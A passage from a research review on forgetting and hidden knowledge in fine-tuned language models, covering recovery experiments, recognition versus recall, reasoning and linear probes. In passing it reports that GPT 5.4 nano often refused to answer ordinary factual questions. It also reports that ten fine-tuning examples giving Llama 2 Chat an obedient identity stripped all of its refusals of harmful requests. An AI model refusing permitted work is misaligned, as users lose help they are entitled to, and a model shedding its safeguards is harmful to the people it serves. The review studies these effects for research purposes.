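The gain on new facts hardly varies, so better retention did not reduce learning. The choice of replayed text matters more than the choice of loss function. Replaying text that Llama wrote from a start marker was enough to protect its scores in the Verilog experiment, but here the same kind of text still allowed considerable forgetting. That text contains no replies to users, and the fine-tuning had changed how the model replies to users.

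Keeping the model's predictions close to the original model's on the answers to the new facts did little to preserve instruction-following, although self-distillation on similar material protected old facts well in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. The results differ mostly because Kaplan and colleagues asked about old facts in the same format as the new ones, whereas writing a letter on instruction requires a very different kind of response.

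On MMLU, the benchmark closest to a test of stored facts, the average score fell by 1.3 points with the best method, slightly more than with no replay. The replayed instructions covered mathematics, code, translation, academic tasks and following instructions, much the same abilities as the benchmarks tested. Shi and colleagues did not check whether the method preserves abilities that the instructions leave out, such as refusing dangerous requests or working with long documents.

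## Is a forgotten fact erased or only out of reach?

When a model stops giving a correct answer, the fact may be gone from its weights, or it may still be there while something else keeps the model from producing it. Accuracy can't distinguish the two, because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. Suppose a model asked for someone's home town gives the correct answer, Boston, a raw score of 9, Chicago 4 and Lima 3. If training lowers Boston's score to 2, the model answers Chicago and has lost what it knew. If training instead adds 8 points to Lima, the model answers Lima, but Boston still leads Chicago by as much as before.

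In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, forgotten facts kept a raised log-probability, which hints that a forgotten fact can still be stored but out of reach. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* traces this distinction to research on human memory, where psychologists separate stored information from accessible information.

### Three tests

One test is to change the prompt. The weights stay the same, so if the new prompt contains no hint of the answer, a correct reply must draw on something the model still holds. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, found that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. They suggest that fine-tuning biases a model towards using its newest abilities rather than destroying the older ones.

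When a prompt helps a model recover a lost answer, it is hard to be sure that the prompt didn't supply it. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of language tasks, then gave them the start of a correct line of reasoning for a task they now failed. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 regained its old score on one task when given the first 30 per cent of the reasoning, and smaller models needed more. But any reasoning beyond the first 20 per cent could contain information about the answer.

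They therefore also searched for meaningless strings of tokens to add to the original instructions. With these additions, the models answered more than 90 per cent of the forgotten questions correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search ran separately for each question and aimed at the correct answer or the start of correct reasoning, and several tasks have only two or three possible answers. The search method comes from work on attacking safety-trained models, so it may also force answers that a model never learned. The result would be stronger evidence if the same search usually failed to produce wrong answers.

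A second test is to retrain the model briefly on some of the old examples and see whether it recalls the others again. A third is to continue training on the new data alone and keep testing the old facts. Both work best with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays assigned at random to invented people. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so if the model again recalls facts it was not retrained on, it must have retained something about them.

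### Retraining on other old facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used the second test and coined the term "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance that does not come from losing the underlying knowledge. They trained a small model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, built the same way as Allen-Zhu and Li's, and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

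Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent in the first 150 updates. At 48 questions per batch, those updates covered at most 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so little training could erase so many facts. They took copies of the model from different points in the run, trained each copy once on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates scored nearly 100 per cent, and a copy from the end of the run scored 96 per cent. Without this retraining, accuracy on the old questions never rose above about 20 per cent after the initial drop.

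The recovered scores count only answers that are entirely correct, while the scores during fine-tuning are based on the first token alone, so the comparison, if anything, understates the recovery. However, the retraining was extensive, using half of the old data, which came to at least 150,000 questions. At least 96 per cent of the answers survived. The other 4 per cent may be lost, or this retraining may not have been enough to recover them.

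Zheng and colleagues also report a recovery from ten examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, and the share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 per cent to zero. They then trained it for ten passes on ten other harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and the share rose to about 99 per cent. The biographies are better evidence of what survived, because a model can't learn one person's birthday from other people's. Refusing is a single habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a capable model that had never had any safety training.

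They explain performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. It isn't literally a sum, because a model that doesn't know a birthday can't name it however well it understands the question. In their measurements of the weights, the first 150 updates mostly reversed changes from when the model learned to answer the old questions, and the layers nearest the input seemed to matter most. Freezing those layers during fine-tuning raised the final score on the old questions from 11 to 44 per cent. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 per cent.

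### Recall that returns without help

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that a model recovered some forgotten facts while training only on new ones. The researchers first trained a small model on biographies of 4,000 invented people, divided into two equal groups. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers in half and used one half for each group. Once the model had learned every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people.

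When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from the second group's half, recall of the second group stayed mostly intact, but recall of the first group fell to 12 per cent within about 50 updates. It then partly recovered before declining again, to 29 per cent after 1,200 updates. These three phases were clearer in a version of the model with feed-forward blocks, which the first version lacked. In that version, recall of the first group fell to 53 per cent after 30 updates, rose to 93 per cent and then fell to 75 per cent.

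The first group never reappeared in the training data, and the new biographies contained no information about its members, so the recovery is behavioural evidence that something about the forgotten facts had survived.

The answer probabilities show this even when recall is at its lowest. When the first model recalled only 12 per cent of the first group's facts, it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in the same half for 86 per cent of them. As with Boston and Lima, the correct answers had mostly fallen behind answers from the other half. This check requires no retraining or waiting, but it does require access to the probabilities and a good guess about which wrong answers have become more probable.

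### How the facts disappear and come back

The researchers explain the three phases with a simplified memory. Each question about a fact produces a hidden state, which is a list of activations, and the final layer reads the answer from it. Questions about a person's employer use similar words whoever the person is, so their hidden states have a lot in common.

At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers all lie in one half. Every new fact therefore pushes the model towards that half. Because the questions are so similar, this push also shifts the hidden states of all the old facts by about the same amount. The differences between those hidden states, which determine who worked where, hardly change. But every answer in the favoured half now scores higher, which puts the correct answers for the first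 group at a disadvantage.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer reads it. If σ is the size of the part that is specific to one fact, and s is the size of the common shift at right angles to it, then

specific part's share of the length = σ / √(s² + σ²)

With σ = 3 and s = 4, the share is 0.6. If s grows to 40, the share falls to about 0.07, and the final layer can barely read the specific part. Early on, this helps the model with the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers, so training makes the shift larger. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which new person, the large shift obscures useful information. Training then reduces the shift, which makes the old facts readable again too.

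The slow erosion has a different cause. Learning each new fact also slightly shifts the hidden states for old facts, by amounts that depend on accidental similarities between the facts. These shifts differ from one old fact to the next, and nothing in the training reverses them, so they accumulate.

In simulations of this memory, removing the normalisation made the collapse permanent, and drawing the new answers from both halves left only gradual forgetting. The timing in the trained model is also consistent with the recovery having to wait until the model has learned the new facts individually. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, recall reached its lowest point anywhere from update 34 to update 100, but the model had always learned between 36 and 44 per cent of the new facts by then. With only 125 new people, however, the figure was 89 per cent.

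The researchers found more direct support by adjusting the trained model's outputs. For each attribute, they calculated the average change in each possible answer's raw score across the first group's facts, then subtracted it. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. When they instead kept the average change and discarded everything specific to individual facts, the model still showed a collapse and recovery, though shallower.

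In the simplified memory, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the others from 17 to 50 per cent, but their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent. This suggests that replaying some facts counteracts the shift they share with the rest, but does little against damage specific to each one. Replay seemed to protect unreplayed biographies much more in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so a good part of the forgetting there may have been reversible.

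It is less clear that this mechanism explains the collapse that Zheng and colleagues observed. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests that the common shift may be one form of the loss of task alignment they described. But the new people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment had birthdays, employers and other details drawn from the same lists as the old people, and in the newer experiment this arrangement led to slow, steady forgetting. The new questions may have had something else in common that produced a shift, but neither study tests this.

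### The collapse in a pretrained model

The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, using facts the model already knew and new answers that shared no first token with the old ones. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87 per cent of the old facts. After 80 updates on facts about 250 invented people, it recalled 28 per cent of the old facts and 3 per cent of the new ones. By update 400, recall of the old facts had risen only to 38 per cent. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall fell more gradually and never recovered.

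The researchers attribute the difference to what the names reveal. An invented person's name gives no clue to the person's employer, but the name of a car model suggests a carmaker. A shift common to all the new facts therefore keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers, so training creates no pressure to reverse it. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of facts also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and they tested only one pretrained model.

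The researchers edited copies of the model to test whether the old facts were still there. For each weight matrix in the model's main blocks, they removed the largest single component of the total change since the start of fine-tuning. This component typically made up about 15 per cent of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Updates | Old facts recalled, unedited | Old facts recalled, edited | New facts recalled, unedited | New facts recalled, edited |
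|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size made no difference to recall of the old facts, so the effect doesn't come merely from making the changes smaller. The edit also removed many of the new facts, so it may partly rewind the training. To check this, the researchers compared each edited model with the unedited model at the point in training when it knew equally many new facts. For products, the edited model in the last row recalls 79 per cent of the old facts, while the unedited model recalled 72 per cent when it knew 66 per cent of the new ones. Returning to that earlier checkpoint could therefore have regained 17 of the 24 points that the edit restores, and the edit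 adds 7 more. Earlier in training, the edit's advantage was as large as 15 points.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) also reports a temporary drop. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights on common-sense questions it had answered wrongly, and retested it on questions it had answered correctly. The share it still got right fell sharply while it learned the new answers, then partly recovered over 25 passes. They warn that an early test can miss a later recovery, and that a test only at the end can miss a large temporary loss. This recovery is weaker evidence about stored facts than recovery on random biographies, because practice on similar multiple-choice questions could help the model work out the old answers again.

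### Fast suppression, slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied what happens when fine-tuning leaves out something from pretraining but teaches nothing new. They used an artificial grammar that expands one symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on through four levels, producing 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They pretrained the model on all six, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three.

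The share of deleted expansions in the sequences the model generated soon fell from one half to nearly zero, but the model could still interpret them. When a given sequence contained deleted expansions but its last token followed from permitted ones, the model still predicted that token almost as well as possible. Replacing a permitted expansion in the text with a deleted synonym also left the model's activations nearly unchanged. Both abilities declined at about the same time, after orders of magnitude more updates than the model had taken to all but stop generating the deleted expansions. The prediction test is behavioural, so researchers could have used it to detect the surviving knowledge without measuring activations.

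The two processes depend differently on the learning rate, η. The optimiser that Luo and colleagues used, Adam, keeps the size of each update to a weight at roughly η. If every update pushes the weight in the same direction, it has moved about ηt after t updates. If the directions are random, the movements partly cancel, and it has moved only about η√t. The number of updates needed to move a distance d is therefore

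- d / η under a steady push
- (d / η)² under random movement

In runs with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, the number of updates before suppression scaled inversely with the learning rate, and the number before the model lost its representations of the deleted expansions scaled inversely with the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make suppression take ten times as many updates and the loss of representations a hundred times as many.

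Luo and colleagues conclude that the deeper forgetting comes from random differences between training batches, which slowly move the weights. They tested this by changing the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. Use of the deleted expansions then levelled off at a small value, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Gently pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the suppression.

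They also trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French from sentence to sentence, then continued with English only. The model stopped writing French well before the hundredth update, but its ability to use French context to predict an English sentence began to deteriorate only after about 100 updates. Until then, retraining on bilingual text brought French back immediately. After that, relearning was much slower. Training on French alone gave similar results, as did a version with English and Turkish.

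French was hidden but intact for only a short interval. A hundred updates in this experiment amount to about 3.3 million tokens, far fewer than developers typically use in continued pretraining. Luo and colleagues found a similar separation in larger models trained to write code, but only in some cases. The length of the interval evidently varies a lot. Individual facts also may not fade in the same way as grammar rules and whole languages.

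In both the biographies and the grammar, models lost access quickly and content more slowly. But the loss of access partly reversed in the biographies, where the common shift eventually interfered with the new facts. In the grammar, the deleted expansions stayed suppressed because the fine-tuning data never required them again.

### When nothing comes back

A failed recovery is much harder to interpret than a successful one. While OLMo trained on products, it never regained its old facts without intervention, but the edit restored most of the lost ones. Someone who saw only its answers could easily have concluded that the facts had been erased.

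Changing the prompt can fail in the same way. Luo and colleagues gave their model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted expansions, and let it generate the rest. Nearly every expansion in the half it generated was a permitted one. That half usually fitted the first correctly, which requires interpreting the deleted expansions, so the model could still interpret them even though the prompt did not get it to use them.

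Slow relearning is ambiguous too. In a single run, the longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the model took to start using the deleted expansions again, even while its representations of them were intact. Fine-tuning had kept making the expansions less probable, and retraining had to undo this first. Relearning the lowest level of the grammar took longer than learning it from scratch, while relearning the higher levels was much faster until the representations had decayed. Relearning faster than an untrained model learns is therefore good evidence that something survived, but slow relearning doesn't show that everything was lost.

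*Sleeping Secrets* (2026), which studies private information in fine-tuned models, uses "hidden" to describe only behaviour, so low direct recovery implies neither that the information has been deleted nor that it is stored intact. For instance, a model that no longer produces a fact may still recognise it, and a test of recall alone would miss this.

Even a clear recovery doesn't show where or in what form the model held the fact. Both versions of the biography model went through collapse, recovery and erosion, so their recall curves have the same general shape. In the version without feed-forward blocks, the weights with which attention passes on information accounted for 84 per cent of the common shift. In the other, attention and the feed-forward blocks each accounted for about half. To find this difference, the researchers had to restore groups of weights to their earlier values and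 measure the hidden states.

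## Does a wrong answer mean that the fact was never learned?

A model that answers a question wrongly may still identify the right answer when shown it, complete a passage with it, or reach it after some reasoning. This is true both of facts the model has just been trained on and of facts that seem forgotten but later return. Whether a fact counts as learned therefore depends partly on how experimenters test for it.

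### Recognition before production

Davidson and colleagues compared two common ways of testing a model, asking it for an answer and asking it to judge a proposed one. They call the difference in accuracy the generation-verification gap. They invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten training sentences for each fact. They fully fine-tuned eight models, one small (3 to 4 billion weights) and one larger (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. After every pass through these sentences, they asked the models, for example, what cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and whether Hoibalbali cures it.

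All eight models learned to recognise facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could judge statements well above chance but produce almost none of the answers. More training usually closed this gap, and did so faster in the larger models, but the small Phi model still had a gap at the end of training.

Recognition scores here are balanced accuracy, which gives true and false statements equal weight, so chance is 50 per cent. Davidson and colleagues also asked each question in two forms, whether the answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, so that a model's habit of replying "True" would not raise its score.

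Part of the gap between judging a statement and producing a name comes from the tests. Judging a statement takes one choice between two words, while producing "Hoibalbali" requires getting several tokens right. If a name has four tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.7, sampling produces the whole name 0.7⁴ ≈ 24 per cent of the time.

The false statements may also have been too easy to reject. Those described in the paper's appendix pair an invented answer with a real question, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could reject that statement based on training data about malaria treatments, and accept the true statement because both names are familiar from training, without having learned which invented cure belongs to which invented disease. Davidson and colleagues avoided pairing two invented names because they thought such statements had no clear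 answer, but pairing a cure from one invented fact with a disease from another would have made a harder and more informative test.

The smoothly falling training loss hides the gap between recognising an answer and producing it. Suppose the answer is a single token whose probability in the training sentence rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The loss on that token falls from 13.8 to 4.6. The model still hardly ever produces the answer, but the answer is now ten thousand times as likely, which may be enough for the model to distinguish it from a false one. When the probability reaches 0.6, the loss is 0.5 and greedy decoding produces the answer. The loss falls at every stage, so the curve doesn't show when recognition or production begins.

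### After more training, and after a correction

In the next phase, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. Recognition declined gradually and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. The loss on the original sentences kept rising after recognition had levelled off, so it was a poor guide to recognition, as it had been during learning. Testing only whether the models could produce the answers would have greatly overestimated how much they had forgotten.

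Davidson and colleagues imitated a changing fact by rewriting every training sentence about it with a new answer and training the models on the rewritten sentences. The models began producing the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked to judge the two answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new training data contradicts the old answer, as they point out, and news reports rarely contradict old answers either.

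Whether accepting both answers is a mistake depends on the fact. A disease can have two cures, so a model trained first on one and then on the other can be right to accept both. A political party usually has only one leader at a time, so the old answer is out of date once a new leader takes over. Separate results for these two kinds of fact would show how much of the effect is an error.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

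Davidson and colleagues looked for the same gap in real facts, using the closed GPT and Gemini models. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they asked the models for the closing value of the S&P 500 share index on 100 days, the final scores of 50 professional basketball games and the winning numbers of 40 lottery draws. They made false versions of these facts by moving the index value by up to 2 per cent, changing scores by one to ten points, or altering two of the five main lottery numbers.

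The models did best on share prices and worst on lottery numbers, and they generally did better on recent years. They could often recognise the facts in between but not reliably produce them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score 50 per cent of the time, accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a false one 88 per cent of the time.

The averages over all three subjects are less convincing. Suppose that a model judges correctly every fact it can produce and guesses on the rest. If it can produce a share k, its balanced accuracy will be k + (1 − k)/2. The last column gives this figure:

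| Model | Answers produced correctly | Balanced accuracy | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

The models scored almost exactly what guessing would give, except for GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than chance and often refused to produce answers. These averages are therefore no evidence that the models recognise facts they can't produce, although poor scores in some years could offset a real gap between recognition and production in others. The basketball result does suggest a gap, since guessing would give 75 per cent and GPT 5.4 scored 84. Partial memory might explain it, because a model that remembers only who won can reject some of the false game scores. This objection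 doesn't apply to the experiment with invented facts, where the models scored well above 50 per cent when they could produce almost nothing.

Davidson and colleagues also looked for traces of outdated answers in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. They asked models whether a song held a given position in a given week. The odds that GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash rejected a false claim were about 40 per cent lower when the song had held that position in a nearby week than when it was a random song from the top ten. This resembles accepting an old answer after a fact has changed, but both chart entries remain true of their own weeks, so the models may just be confusing dates.

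Testing only true statements can overstate what a model knows. When GPT 5.4 mini was set to reason more before answering, it accepted 91 per cent of true statements, up from 71, but rejected only 43 per cent of false ones, down from 54. Most of the apparent gain in knowledge was a greater tendency to accept statements, whether true or false.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall, using only the model's answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data. To test storage, they gave the model the text that comes before the answer. One passage, about the Scottish band Love and Money, breaks off after "along with bassist", and the model has to supply "Bobby Paterson". In a second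 version, the passage ends with a question. The model attempts each version eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if most of its answers to either version are right.

A fact counts as known only if the model answers four questions correctly most of the time without seeing the passage. Two differently worded questions ask for the bassist, and the other two ask which band he formed with three former members of another group.

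By these definitions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85 per cent in the model with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent in the one with 27 billion. The share encoded but not recalled did not shrink in the same way, and reached 40 per cent without reasoning.

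Facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages were only slightly less likely to be encoded than facts from popular ones, but much harder to recall. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are:

| Source of the fact | Encoded | Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | Encoded facts recalled with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth of pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least viewed fifth of pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

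This casts some doubt on the idea that models know little about obscure subjects because they never learn the facts. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, since even its least read pages are more prominent than most of what people write.

The definitions exaggerate the difference between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 93 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would know only 0.93⁴ ≈ 75 per cent of the facts. But the strict definition of knowledge can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5 failed on 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded even when only the two questions about the bassist, or their equivalents, counted.

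A model might also infer the missing answer from the passage without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that the passage does not reveal, and the smallest Gemma model failed on 85 per cent of the facts, which suggests that most are hard to guess. But larger models guess better. Running the same tests on passages about events after a model's training cut-off would show how often it can infer the answer from context alone.

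The phrase "lost keys" in the title suggests that the model has stored the fact and lacks only a way to reach it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that the failure may come from how the model stored the fact during training. Their model tied a person's employer to the preceding sentences of a biography rather than to the person's name. A model that did this would pass the storage test and fail the knowledge test.

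Calderon and colleagues also reinterpret the reversal curse. Models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but when given four options to choose from, they did about as well on the reversed questions, or better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the association in both directions. A simpler explanation is possible, though. If a question asks for Bobby Paterson's band and lists "Love and Money" as an option, a model that has learned only the direction from band to bassist can still choose correctly by checking whether he fits that band.

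### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can help them recall facts as well as do mathematics, even though there seems to be little to work out when the question is who played bass in a band. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20 per cent of those not encoded. These models also became more consistent, which would not happen if reasoning merely led them to try a wider range of guesses.

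Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied how this works in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, all of which can answer with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and sampled 100 answers per question. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the right answer has probability p on each attempt, then

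pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p of a correct answer on a single attempt is 0.001, 100 attempts include the right answer about 10 per cent of the time. If reasoning raises p to 0.02, this rises to 87 per cent, although a single attempt would still almost always fail. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and both collections, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

A high pass@k is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few plausible answers. One of the questions is what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, and a hundred varied guesses at a recent year would probably include the right one. This is less of a problem for EntityQuestions, because the questions chosen have many possible answers.

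Reasoning seems to help partly because it gives the model extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on EntityQuestions. Including the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

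Reasoning also helps by letting the model recall related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, while filler text of similar length recovered much less.

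The paper concludes that related facts account for most of the benefit, but this may not hold for a single attempt. Elsewhere it reports accuracies of 27.9 and 56.9 per cent with ordinary reasoning. If those figures are comparable with the others, meaningless filler alone produced most of the improvement.

Recalling false facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct after 71.1 per cent of reasoning chains whose facts were all true, and after 32.2 per cent of those with at least one false fact. Much of this difference arises because false facts and wrong answers are both more common on hard questions. When Gekhman and colleagues compared chains for the same question, the difference was much smaller but remained.

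Davidson and colleagues found no such benefit when they raised the reasoning effort from low to medium. The share of answers that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 produced correctly barely changed. This doesn't really conflict with the other two studies, which compared reasoning with no reasoning, because most of the benefit may come from the first bit of reasoning. The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Listing kings can lead a model to the next king, but nothing it could recall about a lottery draw would lead it to the winning numbers.

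How a model reasons can also affect whether it recalls a fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. So a model may have stored a fact even if it reasons first and still answers wrongly.

### Answers that a model never gives

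All these tests rely on a model's outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether its activations contain knowledge that its outputs do not show. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if, averaged over many facts, some internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

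One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. The test for Gemma 2 9B used two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probability of generating an answer was higher for the right one in three of the eight pairs. Its probability of judging an answer correct, when asked, was higher for the right one in five. A linear probe trained on the model's activations scored the right answer higher in all eight.

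Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every kind of fact. Its K was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external score's in relative terms (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma.

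For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9 per cent of all questions, or about one in six of those the models never answered correctly, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. SliCK labels a fact Unknown after 170 wrong answers, so that category may well include some facts that a model has stored.

The best external score always came from having the model judge a proposed answer, which fits the finding that models can recognise more than they produce. In Llama, this score came close to the probe's, so most of the knowledge missing from its generated answers could still be detected by testing its behaviour.

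### Could the classifier be supplying the knowledge?

A linear probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model knows. If the probe were trained on the fact that a certain couple are married, for example, a correct answer about them would not show that the model knew this.

Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the probe's training data. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that no test answer was a person asked about in a training question. Halving the probe's 2,000 training questions hardly affected its performance. Each training question came with one right and one wrong answer, both generated by the model, so the probe couldn't succeed just by learning which answers the model is likely to generate.

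They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. Otherwise, most right answers would come from questions about facts the model had learned, and most wrong answers from questions about facts it hadn't. The probe might then learn to detect whether the model had learned about the subject, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

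These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe had memorised the tested facts. It could still have learned general patterns, such as which record labels or manufacturers are often the right answer, because the same companies can appear in both training and test questions. The best evidence against this explanation is that the probe also had an advantage on questions about marriages, where one person's spouse is almost never another's.

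Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a related check in *LUMOS* on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Linear probes for the model with 7 billion weights scored 80 to 83 out of 100 on questions drawn from the training data, and 61 to 64 on questions about later events. For the largest model, they scored 71 to 78 on the first set and about 51 on the second. If probes supplied much knowledge of their own, they should have done better on the later events. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ye and colleagues had removed every question about later events that any of the models answered correctly even once.

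Another objection is that the definition of hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* requires an internal score that beats every possible external score, but the study tested only three external scores. None of the three was trained, whereas the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the same examples but given only output probabilities from several prompts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out much of the apparently hidden knowledge. The probe has a well-established advantage over ordinary questioning, but it has not been shown to outperform the best possible questioning.

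### What a single question can support

A right answer is good evidence of learning when the fact is invented, the untrained model fails the same question and the question's wording is new. If the fact is real and has few plausible answers, a right answer may just be a lucky guess. A right answer also does not show whether the model could answer the reversed question or would still accept an outdated answer.

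A wrong answer shows only that the model does not give the fact in reply to that question under those conditions. That may be all a user needs to know. Before claiming that the model never learned the fact, an experimenter would have to test it with other wordings, the original context, matched true and false statements, and questions that require reasoning from the fact. Even if the model failed all of these tests, a better prompt might draw the fact out.

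Researchers who inject facts into a model, unlike those who study closed models, have a copy of the model from before the training. They can give both copies the same tests, and even train the same kind of probe on each. If the trained copy recognises an invented fact more reliably than the earlier copy, it must have retained something from the training, even if it never produces the answer. A high score is no evidence of learning if the earlier copy does equally well.

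## What can behaviour not reveal about the inside of a model?

Behavioural tests can show that a proposed mechanism is wrong, but they seldom show which mechanism is right, because many different computations can produce the same outputs. For example, the XOR function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when they differ. One network might compute whether at least one input is 1 and then exclude the case where both are. Another might detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" separately, and output 1 in either case. Both networks give the same output for all four possible pairs of inputs, so even testing every pair would not distinguish them.

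*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the argument a general form. Let o stand for everything that researchers observe, and z for the hidden state that they want to know about. A theory of how the two are related supplies q(z | o), the probability of each hidden state given the observations. Together with the observed frequencies p(o), it gives

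p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

Theories that disagree about a model's hidden states can predict the same behaviour. Suppose a model fails 100 questions it could once answer. Under one theory it has kept 90 of those facts, and under another it has kept 10. Both theories predict 100 wrong answers, so asking the same questions again would not favour either one.

When several theories fit the same behaviour, researchers can choose between them if other assumptions rule out all but one, or if they make a new kind of observation for which the theories predict different results. For example, they can retrain the model on some of the old facts, because the two theories predict different amounts of recovery on the rest. Kaplan and colleagues likewise used random identifiers to separate explanations that had all predicted the same damage. Behavioural experiments can therefore reveal a good deal about mechanisms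 if someone has described the candidates precisely enough for them to predict different outputs, but they can't rule out a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

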